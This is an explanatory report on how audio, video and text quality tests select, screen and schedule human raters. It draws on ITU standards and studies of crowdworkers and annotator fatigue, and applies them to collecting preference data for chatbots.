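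Audio researchers have sometimes used the best achievable result as the reference. Noise-removal software for hearing aids cannot fully recover clean speech from a noisy recording, so *Deep Denoising for Hearing Aid Applications* (2018) used the output of an ideal version of the noise filter as the reference in its MUSHRA test. Twenty listeners rated the new system as equal to this reference in some conditions. Such a reference limits what the test can show, because a system already at the top of the scale cannot score higher.

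A developer could use an expert's answer as the hidden original for text, but a chatbot might write a better one. A rater who preferred the chatbot's answer would not necessarily be careless, so the developer cannot require every rater to put the expert's answer first.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) handles this by asking two separate questions. Its 100 raters saw an AI answer beside a real one from a question-and-answer site, without labels and in random order. They chose which looked more like a real user's answer and which they would endorse. BS.1116 counts any departure from the original as a fault, so it does not need the second question.

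The faults added to damaged answers must also be ones that informed readers agree are faults. A wrong sum meets this test, but removing a caveat may improve an answer for someone who finds caveats tiresome. Raters who reliably catch wrong sums may still miss flattery or misplaced confidence, so the developer has to test for those faults separately.

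## Selecting, training and excluding raters

Hidden references and damaged copies also show which raters can detect the faults. A rater who cannot hear a codec's distortion scores it more or less at random, and enough such scores can hide a real difference between codecs. Laboratories try to exclude these raters before the test (pre-screening) or discard all their scores afterwards under a stated rule (post-screening). The ITU warns that a carelessly applied rule may bias the result, so it tells laboratories to describe the rule in their report for readers to judge.

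### Hearing, experience and training

Laboratories first check a rater's hearing, as television laboratories check eyesight and colour vision, and then consider the rater's experience. For BS.1116 tests, the ITU wants only raters who are expert at detecting small faults, and this expertise matters more as codecs get better. The aim is to find faults that ordinary listeners might notice only after using a codec for a long time, so the results do not have to represent the public.

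Faults in MUSHRA tests are easier to hear, but ITU still recommends experienced listeners because they give reliable results more quickly. ITU's standard for television pictures, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), known as BT.500, allows either experts or novices. It excludes anyone who has worked on developing the system closely enough to know it in detail. A chatbot company could adopt the same rule, since its engineers may recognise their model's style.

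In training before a BS.1116 test, raters learn the equipment, the scale and the kinds of fault they will hear. For the most sensitive tests, they also hear all the material they will later grade. ITU suggests training them in groups of about three so that they can point out faults to one another, although each later takes the test alone. Good training can turn some people who start with little ability into experts for that test, and raters should finish it with a stable sense of the scale.

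In BT.500, by contrast, the training pictures show the full range of faults but come from outside the test. The first session also starts with about five dummy presentations to let raters' opinions settle, and the laboratory discards the scores from these.

Group training works for codecs because trainees can settle disagreements by listening to the original recording. If one reports a hiss, the others can check whether the original has it too. Trainees who discuss letters of condolence have no such reference and may adopt the taste of the most confident person. Developers can safely train raters together to spot wrong sums and invented quotations, but should probably let them form their own views on tone.

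Training does not always work. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Elizabeth Clark and colleagues tried three quick ways of teaching people to recognise text written by GPT-3, an early large language model. Accuracy rose to 55% at best, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Measuring a rater's skill

After training, the laboratory can run a pilot, a small test with clips that cover the full range of faults in the main test. ITU's MUSHRA standard uses two criteria to assess raters. Discrimination is "the ability to perceive differences between test items", and reliability is "the closeness of repeated ratings of the same test item". To measure reliability, the laboratory must play at least some clips twice.

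ITU's *Methods for Assessor Screening* (2014) describes a way to calculate both, called eGauge (short for "expertise gauge"). It works as follows:

1. Each rater scores every clip at least twice. The analyst leaves out the reference and the anchors, since almost anyone can tell those apart.
2. The analyst treats each combination of codec and excerpt as a separate stimulus.
3. For each rater, the analyst calculates how much the scores vary between stimuli and how much they vary between repeats of the same stimulus.
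4. Discrimination is the variation between stimuli divided by the variation between repeats.
5. Reliability is the typical spread of scores across the whole panel divided by this rater's variation between repeats.
6. A computer shuffles the rater's scores among the codecs 150 times and recalculates both measures. The results show what someone who scored at random would achieve, and they set the pass mark.
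7. The analyst keeps only the raters who exceed the pass mark on both measures.

The two measures can differ widely. In this example, three raters each hear three codecs twice:

| Rater | Codec A | Codec B | Codec C | Variation between repeats | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 78 | 60, 63 | 40, 41 | 2.3 | 319 |
| 2 | 52, 50 | 51, 52 | 50, 51 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 100, 80 | 60, 40 | 20, 0 | 200 | 16 |

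Rater 2 has the best reliability, but only because they score everything at about 51. Rater 3 ranked the codecs in the same order both times and separated them clearly, but has by far the worst reliability because their second set of scores was 20 points lower. The reliability formula compares each rater's error with the panel's spread instead of the rater's own, so it gives lower reliability to raters who use a lot of the scale.

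ITU's document gives inconsistent rules for excluding raters. One passage excludes only those who fall below both pass marks, while a table and the later text exclude anyone who falls below either. The second rule fits the purpose better, because the first would keep rater 2.

eGauge also calculates how closely each rater agrees with the panel. The analyst plots this figure but doesn't use it to exclude anyone.

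### The MUSHRA exclusion rules

In the main test, MUSHRA has two simpler rules, based on the unmarked original and the 7 kHz anchor. The laboratory excludes a rater who

- scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the test items, or
- scores the mid anchor above 90 on more than 15% of them.

In a test with 12 excerpts, 15% is 1.8, so a rater can make either mistake once but not twice.

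As an exception to the second rule, the laboratory should not exclude anyone on the basis of an excerpt if more than 25% of raters score its mid anchor above 90. The filter may have degraded that excerpt only slightly, which could easily happen with a recording that has few high frequencies, like the piano notes described earlier.

MUSHRA has a more lenient rule for unusual scores given to the codecs themselves. The analyst flags any score that falls outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half (the interquartile range). If the middle half of the scores for one clip runs from 50 to 62, its width is 12, so the analyst flags anything below 32 or above 80. The laboratory then looks for a technical fault or a slip, and may ask whether the score reflected the rater's real opinion. It deletes the score only if it finds an error.

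### Why BS.1116 rejects screening by agreement

BS.1116 allows removing raters after a test if they cannot identify known differences, but it calls removing raters because their scores differ from the average "never justifiable".

BS.1116 can be this strict because every trial includes the unmarked original. The analyst subtracts the original's grade from the codec's. A listener who hears the codec's faults will average below zero, while one who guesses will average about zero.

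A statistical test then checks whether the rater's average is far enough below zero:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of trials)

Suppose a rater's differences over 16 trials average −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Then t is −0.3 / (0.6 / 4) = −2.0. The rater passes because t is below the cutoff of −1.75, which about 5% of guessers would also meet. With an average of −0.1, t would be −0.67 and the rater would fail.

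Easy trials can let a rater pass who only guesses on the hard ones. A rater might guess on 12 hard trials, giving six differences of +0.5 and six of −0.5, but hear an obvious fault in four others and give each a difference of −3. The average over all 16 is −0.75 and t is about −2.1, so this rater passes without having heard any subtle faults. If the analyst leaves out the four easy trials, t is 0. The ITU therefore recommends dropping easy items from this calculation, for instance those with an average difference between −2 and −4 across all raters. Items that nobody can distinguish from the original make experts look like guessers, so the analyst may leave those out too.

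Passing the test does not prove that a rater's scores are sensible. ITU gives the example of a rater who identifies the codec correctly in every trial and gives it 1.0, "very annoying", every time. ITU forbids deleting these scores, because the experimenter would then be shaping the data to fit a preconception. In a large enough panel, one such rater has little effect on the average. If 19 experts give an average difference of −1 and this rater gives −4, the average moves only to −1.15. An experimenter who still distrusts the results has to repeat the whole test with new raters.

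The result of this kind of screening also depends on the test. A rater who hears the faults of one codec may miss those of a better one, so a laboratory can accept a rater's scores in one experiment and reject the same person's scores in the next.

### Why video laboratories compare raters with the panel

Under video standards, the analyst instead compares each person's scores with everyone else's. In many video tests, people give each clip a single score, which doesn't directly show whether they can see the faults.

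One rule in BT.500 counts each rater's extreme scores, normally those more than two standard deviations from the average for the clip. The laboratory removes a rater if extreme scores make up more than 5% of the rater's total and the numbers of high and low ones are similar, meaning that they differ by less than 30% of their sum. For example, a person who rates 100 clips and gives five scores that are too high and three that are too low would be removed, but a person with eight that are too high would not. The rule therefore removes erratic raters but keeps those who are consistently generous or severe. ITU restricts it to small panels of non-experts, for example fewer than 20, and to a single use per experiment.

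A second rule in BT.500 excludes raters whose scores correlate too weakly with the panel's averages. The threshold is 0.85 or 0.7, depending on the method, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and it is lower when the panel as a whole agrees less. A generous rater can pass this rule too, because adding a point to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of video quality* (P.913, 2021) made pre-screening optional and included a method for removing raters afterwards by correlation. ITU deleted P.913 in February 2024 after moving its content into the main video standard, P.910. Pinson (2025) explains in *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913* that P.913 had contained newer methods that experts did not yet fully trust.

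These rules catch careless raters, though not equally well. In *A Framework for Simulating Subjective Experiments*, Viola and Janowski (2025) generated scores for 24 simulated viewers and 160 clips, then shuffled some viewers' scores as if a computer had attached them to the wrong clips. P.910's correlation rule, which removes viewers below 0.75 and then recalculates the averages, caught every fully random viewer, even when random viewers were the majority. BT.500's counting rule did worse, even in a simulation where the honest viewers were unusually precise. It caught a single random viewer about 90% of the time, and none once 17 of the 24 were random. The comparison is slightly unfair to BT.500's rule, because ITU recommends it for panels smaller than 24.

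With 10 viewers scoring at random and no screening, the typical error in a clip's average was about 0.52 points on the five-point scale. The counting rule roughly halved this error, and the correlation rule reduced it further. The unscreened averages still had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true quality, because random scores mostly pull every average towards the middle of the scale and do much less to change the order of the clips.

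Both rules almost never removed an honest viewer in these simulations. But the simulated honest viewers differed only in how generously and how precisely they rated. Each clip had the same true quality for all of them, so none could sincerely prefer a clip that the others disliked. The low rate of false alarms therefore does not show that the rules would keep honest viewers with unusual tastes.

BT.500 also describes a softer method, which resembles the one that *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) proposed as an alternative to the standard rejection rules. The analyst estimates each rater's generosity and inconsistency, corrects for the generosity, and gives inconsistent raters less weight. If one rater's remaining errors are typically half a point and another's are a whole point, the first counts four times as much, because the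 weight is inversely proportional to the square of the error. No rater loses all influence, but a rater whose taste differs from the others' will lose some, because the formula counts that difference as inconsistency.

Practitioners disagree about whether to screen raters. Pinson (2015) writes in *Subject Screening* that many psychologists consider a difference between raters genuine if the experimenter cannot explain it, and would keep it in the data. On that view, it is reasonable to remove someone who used the scale backwards, gave every clip the same score, or rated how enjoyable the programme was when asked about picture quality. Pinson suggests that a very low correlation threshold, such as 0.30, would probably catch only people who misunderstood the task. Another option is to analyse the data with and without screening and report any conclusion that changes.

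### The effect on minority preferences

Developers of language models often choose raters by how closely their judgments agree with other people's. OpenAI, for example, selected raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, partly by how well their rankings matched those of its researchers. This is a reasonable test when the question has a right answer, but on matters of taste it selects raters who share the researchers' taste. Choosing raters who agree with the majority similarly favors those who share the panel's taste.

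Suppose that 100 careful people compare a short answer with a detailed one, and 70 prefer the short one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of about 0.85. The developer then removes people who often disagree with the majority, and half of those who like detail go:

| | All raters | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the short answer | 70 | 70 |
| Prefer the detailed answer | 30 | 15 |
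| Share for the short answer | 70% | 82% |
| Reward gap | 0.85 | 1.54 |
| Chance that two random raters agree | 58% | 71% |

The reward gap has almost doubled, so a model trained on these votes will favour short answers more strongly than the original 100 people did. The higher agreement also makes the dataset look more reliable, even though the raters were no more careful.

Some forms of agreement screening rate a sincere dissenter as less reliable than a careless rater. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) screened people who compared pairs of light fields, which are images that let the viewer shift the viewpoint. It used everyone else's choices to estimate how likely each person was to pick each side, and removed people whose actual choices were exceptionally improbable. Suppose the others' choices give A an 80% chance in every pair. On the usual logarithmic measure,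 someone who always picks A scores −0.22 per pair, someone who picks at random averages −0.92, and someone who sincerely prefers B every time scores −1.61, the worst of the three.

For single ratings, *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment* (2025) proposes removing anyone whose scores are on average more than one standard deviation from the panel's. This rule could exclude a severe rater who ranks the pictures in the same order as everyone else.

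BS.1116's principle handles these cases better. A developer can include pairs in which one answer contains an error that informed people would recognise, and repeat some of the other pairs with the positions swapped. The person who always prefers detail should find the errors and choose the same answers again, while the person who chooses at random will do neither.

This approach can still narrow the range of opinion, because ability and taste may be correlated. If non-native speakers miss more grammatical errors, a grammar test will exclude more of them and lose their views on everything else. Filtering by consistency can also affect results. Researchers found in 2026 that dropping inconsistent annotators changed a dataset's labels for harm. ITU says that pre-screening makes a test more efficient but may limit the relevance of its results.

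### Setting a pass mark for gold pairs

Gold pairs are pairs with a known right answer, mixed in with the other pairs and not marked. The developer has to decide how many mistakes a rater can make on them. The table shows how often different raters would pass a test of 20 gold pairs, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| Rater's error rate | Passes with at most 3 misses | Passes with at most 5 misses |
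|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.4% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 86.7% | 98.9% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 61.7% |
| 50% (coin-flipper) | 0.13% | 2.1% |

Allowing at most three misses stops almost all raters who guess at random, but it also wrongly removes 1.6% of careful raters with a 5% error rate and 13% of those with a 10% error rate. Allowing five misses keeps nearly all of the careful raters and still stops about 98% of the random guessers. However, someone who pays attention half the time and guesses the rest has an error rate of about 25%, and would now usually pass.

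These figures also depend on the gold answers being right. If the developer has marked one of the 20 wrongly, the three-miss rule removes 6.4% of raters with a 5% error rate, four times as many as before. If some of the "right" answers are matters of taste, a rater with the same error rate who sincerely disagrees with the researchers on three pairs will fail about 53% of the time. Gold pairs therefore need the same undisputed faults as damaged answers, even if that makes them less like the rest of the data.

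VQEG's *Statistical Analysis Methods (SAM)*, from an international group of video quality experts, suggests an even simpler check, which is to screen people during the test by whether they can identify the best and worst quality. This would catch poor raters before they finish, but it would not show whether anyone can judge clips of intermediate quality.

### Do experts and ordinary raters agree?

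A laboratory can save time by using a few experts if they prefer the same systems as everyone else. Olive's *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003) tested whether they do, using four loudspeakers over 18 months. It compared a panel of 12 trained listeners with 256 untrained listeners, including students, audio retailers, marketing staff and professional reviewers.

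The trained listeners ranked the loudspeakers in essentially the same order as the other group but gave lower ratings (Olive, 2008). They also did much better on a measure of performance similar to eGauge's discrimination. On this measure, reviewers performed only about 20% as well as the trained listeners, and audio retailers about 35% as well. Years of professional experience were evidently a poor substitute for testing listeners' ability.

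Later research on headphones produced a similar result. Acoustics Today (2022) reports that preferences were very consistent across 11 test locations for both trained and untrained listeners, and that trained listeners were again more discriminating and consistent.

Codec tests show a partial exception. According to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, one experiment found no difference between the rankings of experts and untrained listeners when the faults affected only tone. Another found that experts gave slightly more weight to faults in the apparent position of sounds. If one codec damages the tone and another damages the stereo image, the two groups might therefore rank them differently.

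The evidence from language is less reassuring. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators assess leading systems from a translation competition. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. They also used a more detailed method, marking individual errors with the whole document in view, so expertise may not explain all of the difference.

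*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Marzena Karpinska and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for stories. English teachers rated human-written text above text from a language model. Crowd workers who had passed strict entry requirements failed to distinguish the two, though their judgements improved when they saw the human and machine versions together. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so experts might also fail to distinguish a current model's text from human writing.

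Loudspeakers are probably different because anyone with normal hearing can hear most of what makes them pleasant. But a mistranslated clause may read well to someone who hasn't studied the original, and a reader without legal training may not notice that a memo cites the wrong rule.

A developer can sometimes replace experts with a larger number of ordinary people. If ordinary raters have the same preferences as experts but their scores have twice the standard deviation, four times as many of them will give an equally precise average. Adding raters does not help when none of them can detect the fault. For example, if a thousand people miss a wrong dose in medical advice, their average score will be precise but wrong.

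Experts are better judges of whether an answer is correct, provided the developer tests them on the actual task. The lawyers in JudgmentBench were qualified, but when they used a marking scheme, they favoured the better answer only slightly more often than chance. The people who will use the chatbot are better judges of tone, length and clarity, because an expert's familiarity with a subject can make a confusing explanation seem clear.

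## Limiting fatigue and workload

Even expert raters get tired. One who hears every fault in the first ten minutes may miss some of them two hours later, so audio standards limit how much a person judges at once.

### Limits on sessions and trials

For BS.1116 tests, ITU limits sessions to 20–30 minutes and suggests scheduling no more than 10–15 trials per session. Raters then rest for at least as long as the session lasted. ITU sets these limits because fatigue could seriously undermine the validity of the judgements. It gives a range because raters set their own pace and can replay the recordings, so the same 12 trials might take one person 15 minutes and another 35.

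MUSHRA also limits what raters hear within each trial. ITU recommends excerpts of about 10 seconds, and preferably no more than 12. Short excerpts tire raters less, and their sound changes little from beginning to end. With a longer excerpt, one rater may judge by the opening and another by a passage near the end. A laboratory can use a longer excerpt if needed, for example to test a sound that moves slowly around the listener, but must justify this in its report. The limit of 12 versions per trial includes the hidden original and the two anchors, leaving room for nine codecs. Asking about only one attribute per trial also reduces the workload.

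Cutting clips much further can make judgments less accurate. In *Optimal Presentation Duration for Video Quality Assessment*, Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues showed viewers compressed videos lasting between 1.5 and 10 seconds. Viewers judged the compression faults more accurately as the clips got longer.

### How much work fits into a day?

A laboratory that schedules 25-minute sessions of 12 trials, with 25-minute rests between them, can fit nine sessions into an eight-hour day. The sessions and rests take 7 hours 5 minutes, which leaves 55 minutes for a longer lunch. Each rater completes 108 trials in 3 hours 45 minutes of listening. The limits allow this schedule, but few people would rate well on it every day.

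Some laboratories ask much less of their listeners. *ODAQ* (2024), a public collection of audio ratings, used 30 MUSHRA trials with eight versions each, split into three sessions of ten. Most listeners took the sessions on different days, so they gave about 80 scores a day. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) kept the same split to avoid fatigue.

Simpler tasks allow far more trials. In *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (2024), each listener rated 160 samples of speech in four sessions of about 20 minutes. Listeners heard each sample three times and gave a different type of rating each time, which works out to about one rating every ten seconds. But even quick ratings become tiring. *A time-scale modification dataset with subjective quality labels* (2020), which tested speeded-up and slowed-down recordings, cut its sessions from 100 files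 to 60 after participants commented on the length. Tests with online workers often use much shorter sessions.

Text annotators often get larger batches. For *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), annotators labelled WhatsApp messages in batches of 100, later 500. The researchers advised them to take regular breaks and not to do the work in one sitting.

Workload depends on the time each item takes as well as the number of items. At nine seconds each, 500 tweets take 75 minutes. A rater comparing two 400-word chatbot answers needs 3 minutes 20 seconds to read both at 240 words a minute, and perhaps another 40 seconds to decide. At that rate, six pairs fit into a 25-minute session, and 54 into the nine-session day. A rater with a quota of 110 pairs would need more than seven hours without a break, or would have to skim.

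It is hard to tell how often this happens because, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the available preference datasets usually lack information about workload, breaks and time on task.

### Fatigue in listening and viewing tests

Experiments suggest that people can feel tired well before their ratings become unreliable. *The Impact of Test Duration on User Fatigue and Reliability* (Schatz, Egger and Masuch, 2012) analysed three laboratory studies in which people rated audio, video and web browsing under different network conditions. The studies measured fatigue with a questionnaire, blink rates and electrocardiograms. After 90 minutes of active testing, participants showed signs of fatigue, but their ratings were still reliable.

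Schatz and colleagues recommend keeping tests like theirs within 90 minutes. That is at least three times ITU's limit for a single session, but the tasks differ. Their participants switched between several kinds of material, and a stalling video is probably easier to notice than the tiny faults in a BS.1116 test. The result is good reason to doubt that 30 minutes is a universal limit, but it only weakly supports longer sessions for the most difficult listening.

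Ratings can also drift without becoming erratic. *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* describes a long test of artificial environmental sounds in which ratings rose slightly but significantly towards the end. A second test, of wind noise in cars, showed a similar effect. The researchers suggest that listeners got used to the faults. According to ITU's MUSHRA standard, however, most inexperienced listeners become more sensitive to faults after hearing them often. A laboratory therefore can't assume which way late ratings will drift. Giving each rater a different random order will at least make the drift affect all systems about equally.

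Practice can also hide fatigue. In *Short-term cognitive fatigue of spatial selective attention after face-to-face conversations* (2025), people found conversation in noise more effortful than conversation in quiet, yet their accuracy on a separate listening task improved between the first session and the last. Steady accuracy over a long test could mean that raters did not tire, or that practice offset their fatigue.

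### Speed and consistency in annotation

Annotators usually speed up as they work, but this is poor evidence of carelessness. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), the time per tweet fell over roughly the first 25 tweets, probably because annotators were learning the task. A developer who discards the fastest answers could therefore lose good work from practised annotators.

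*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports on three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. They completed seven batches of about 500 tweets over ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median time per tweet also fell, from about 20 seconds in training to under nine.

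Speed did not explain the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped most after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about the same time on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disagreed about.

The researchers also looked for "autopilot" labelling, meaning long runs of the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even perfectly attentive annotators would produce an average run of about 1.6 if tweets with the dataset's overall mix of labels arrived in random order.

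Timing had the strongest association with agreement, which was 0.98 for tweets that all three students had labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets they had labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having everyone complete a batch within a set period. This is sensible and easy to do, but the figures do not show that it would raise agreement. The students did the early batches close together and spread the later ones over weeks of tests and deadlines, so timing, experience and outside pressure all changed together. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been in the same room and able to confer.

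There is less evidence about fatigue within a single session. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined a public dataset in which 2,571 online workers had each labelled 200 pictures. The workers averaged 94.9% accuracy, but one was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then became much less accurate. Another got worse in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these two workers because their accuracy changed so clearly, so the examples show that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

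An overall score can hide a decline like this. A worker who gets 99% of the first 120 pictures right and 60% of the last 80 averages about 83%, the same as a worker who stays near 83% throughout. The developer could keep most of the first worker's labels, but only if they recorded where in the session the errors occurred.

Raters can also be inconsistent without drifting. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items a second time. One gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67. Few of the changes were into or out of the "annoying" category. The annotators were unsure about some items, but did not become noticeably harsher or more lenient.

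Long answers could make fatigue worse, although direct evidence is lacking. Agreement among the Setswana annotators fell only slightly with length, from about 0.77 for the shortest tweets to 0.73 for the longest. But the longest group began at just 16 tokens (words or parts of words), far fewer than in most chatbot answers. A tired rater can still read a whole tweet, but may read only the opening of a 900-word answer, or choose it because it looks thorough. If so, fatigue would strengthen the preference for longer answers described earlier. A developer could test this by showing the same pairs early in the session to some raters and late to others.

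### Can stress shift preferences in one direction?

A rater's mood may matter as well as their energy. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one worker said their mood that day could decide whether they labelled a borderline tweet as hate speech. Another needed to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when doing such work. If moods differ from person to person, their effects on the average may largely cancel out.

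Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress could instead push many raters in the same direction, and that people under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer sympathy and strong validation before any practical advice. The strain might come from distressing prompts in the preference task or from other work, such as labelling violent content. This is a hypothesis, as they did not measure raters' stress or show that it changes preferences. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

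Their argument about averaging is sound whether or not the hypothesis is true. Let p be the share of raters who would prefer the sympathetic answer under normal conditions, f the fraction of judgements made under stress, and δ (delta) the average change that stress causes. Then

observed share = p + f × δ

Suppose raters normally split evenly between two answers, a fifth of judgements come from stressed raters, and stress raises the chance of choosing the more sympathetic answer by 15 percentage points. The observed share choosing that answer is then 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 53%. If stress instead raised the chance by 15 points for half of the stressed raters and lowered it by 15 for the other half, the average effect δ would be zero and the share would stay at 50%.

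More votes reduce random error but not the shift that raters share. Going from 100 independent votes to 10,000 cuts the margin of error from about 10 percentage points to about 1, but the result still settles around 53% instead of 50%. Checking whether raters agree does not reveal the shift either, because raters who shift together still agree.

A shared direction is different from a correlation between raters. Suppose 1,000 raters work in five groups of 200, and conditions within each group give their answers a correlation of 0.1. On a standard formula, the effective number of independent raters is

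1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

This raises the margin of error from 3 points to about 14, but it does not by itself favour either answer. The 3-point shift in the earlier example would remain even if every rater worked independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

A small shift in preference rates can grow during training. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the reward gap between two answers. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer rather than the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 3.3. Real training only approximates this, and the effect would matter most if the same bias recurred across many prompts.

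The most direct test would measure whether raters' preference for validating answers grows as they spend more time with distressing material. It requires records that companies keep private, and the analysis would have to account for changes in the tasks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a public pilot with three versions of the open model Tülu 3 8B, taken from successive stages of its training. Each version would answer 200 prompts five times, with the prompts split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. The researchers would then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. The pilot could show whether these measures work, but not whether stressed raters caused any difference between the versions, since the versions also differ in training data and methods.

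Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two preference datasets was systematic and leaned in one direction, so raters' errors may not cancel out. Stress is only one of many possible causes of this inconsistency.

### What to log

To detect fatigue, a developer has to be able to reconstruct each rater's session:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Anonymous rater ID | Comparing a person's early and late answers |
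| Time each item appeared and time of the answer | Measuring time per item and total working time |
| Position in the session | Finding where errors or habits begin |
| Start and end of each break | Telling a rest from a slow answer |
| Topic and length of the item | Separating fatigue from harder material |

Preference datasets often include timestamps, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, but rater IDs are less dependable. Timestamps alone can be ambiguous, because a 15-minute gap might be a rest, a difficult answer or a rush through an hour's quota of another task. The developer should also log changes to the instructions or the models, because either could be mistaken for a change in the raters. For MUSHRA, the ITU suggests recording audio and video of the whole test so that the laboratory can investigate an odd score. That would be intrusive for someone working at home, and a log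 of their answers and breaks is usually enough to check for fatigue.

The developer can place gold pairs early and late in each session. Suppose 100 raters each judge five near the start and five near the end, and the share of correct answers falls from 95% to 90%. With 500 answers at each point, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Five answers from one rater give little information about that rater, so this check is better for setting session length than for deciding whom to exclude.

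Comparisons of accuracy on early and final pairs should use the same raters. If tired raters stop early, only those with the most stamina will reach the final pairs, and average accuracy could rise even if every rater's accuracy fell.

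## Collecting ratings from crowdworkers

In a laboratory, experimenters can make sure that the room is quiet and the headphones work, but an online worker may be listening through a laptop's speakers in a café. Under P.808, the ITU's standard for online listening tests, experimenters therefore test the worker, the equipment and the room during the task. The ITU describes the method as complementary to laboratory tests.

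### Checks inside the task

Platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific let researchers pay large numbers of people to do short online tasks. A P.808 rating task takes a few minutes and contains roughly 5–15 clips. A typical version has these checks:

1. For the hearing test, the worker listens to groups of three digits spoken in noise and types them in.
2. For the headphone check, digits play in the left and right ears by turns. Someone wearing only one earpiece will miss some of them.
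3. For the environment test, the worker hears four pairs of clips and picks the better one in each. The differences are close to the smallest that people can notice in a quiet room (a just-noticeable difference), so background noise hides them.
4. In training, the worker rates clips that cover the whole range of quality. The training comes round again after about an hour.
5. Among the clips to be rated are gold items of obviously excellent or terrible quality.
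6. A trapping question starts like any other clip, but then a voice interrupts and tells the worker to select a particular answer, such as "fair".
7. After the test, the analyst looks for workers who gave nearly every clip the same score.

A gold item shows whether a worker can judge quality, while a trapping question shows only whether they are listening. Trapping clips should look like all the others, so that spotting them takes as much effort as doing the work honestly.

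The ITU's 2018 edition had an annex only for ACR. The 2021 edition also covers DCR, CCR and speech in noise. The free *P.808 Toolkit* runs all four kinds of test on MTurk.

P.808 recommends running a separate qualification task and then inviting a random selection of the people who passed. Naderi and Cutler, who wrote the toolkit, put the qualification into each worker's first rating task instead, and their tests finished four to five times faster. They also kept a pass in the environment test valid for 30 minutes, which cut working time by 40%, but a quiet room can become noisy in that time.

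### Paying workers and using their ratings

The toolkit has one rule for paying a worker and a stricter one for using the ratings:

| Requirement | To be paid | To have ratings used |
|---|---|---|
| Played every clip in full | Yes | Yes |
| Passed the headphone check | Yes | Yes |
| Answered the trapping question correctly | Yes | Yes |
| Passed the environment test | No | Yes |
| Rated the gold item correctly | No | Yes |
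| Gave sufficiently varied scores | No | Yes |

Workers who fail the qualification still get paid for that first task, but the software then blocks them from further ones.

Using separate rules for paying workers and for keeping their ratings seems fair. Someone who listens carefully beside a busy road has done the work, even if the traffic makes their ratings useless. Separate rules also let the experimenter set a strict standard for the data without denying pay to people who may have made an honest mistake.

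### Agreement with laboratory scores

Naderi and Cutler tested whether online tests give the same results as laboratory ones, using 200 speech files from an older ITU experiment. The files covered 50 kinds of transmission damage, and the laboratory had collected 96 votes on each kind. The online test produced about 260 usable votes on each. To match the laboratory, the researchers randomly drew 96 votes per kind, and they repeated the draw ten times.

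The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.954 and typically differed by 0.24 points on the five-point scale. That difference is small compared with the gap between "good" and "fair", but it could easily exceed the gap between two competing systems.

A high correlation can also hide a larger difference in the scores. In *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing*, online and laboratory ratings of speech distortion had a correlation of 0.925 but typically differed by 0.73 points. The online test would have ranked the conditions in much the same order, but its scores could not replace laboratory scores.

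### Intraclass correlation and the five runs

The intraclass correlation measures whether repeated tests give the same scores, as well as the same order. In the version that Naderi and Cutler used, it is

ICC = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance between runs + remaining variance)

Suppose that three systems score 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 on Monday and 3.3, 3.7 and 4.1 on Tuesday. The ordinary correlation between the two days is 1, because every score rises by the same 0.3. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is lower because it also counts the shift between days. The variance between systems is 0.16 and the variance between days is 0.045, so the ICC is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.045), or 0.78. If the score for an unprocessed recording also rose by 0.3, subtracting that recording's score from the others each day makes the two days match and raises the ICC to 1.

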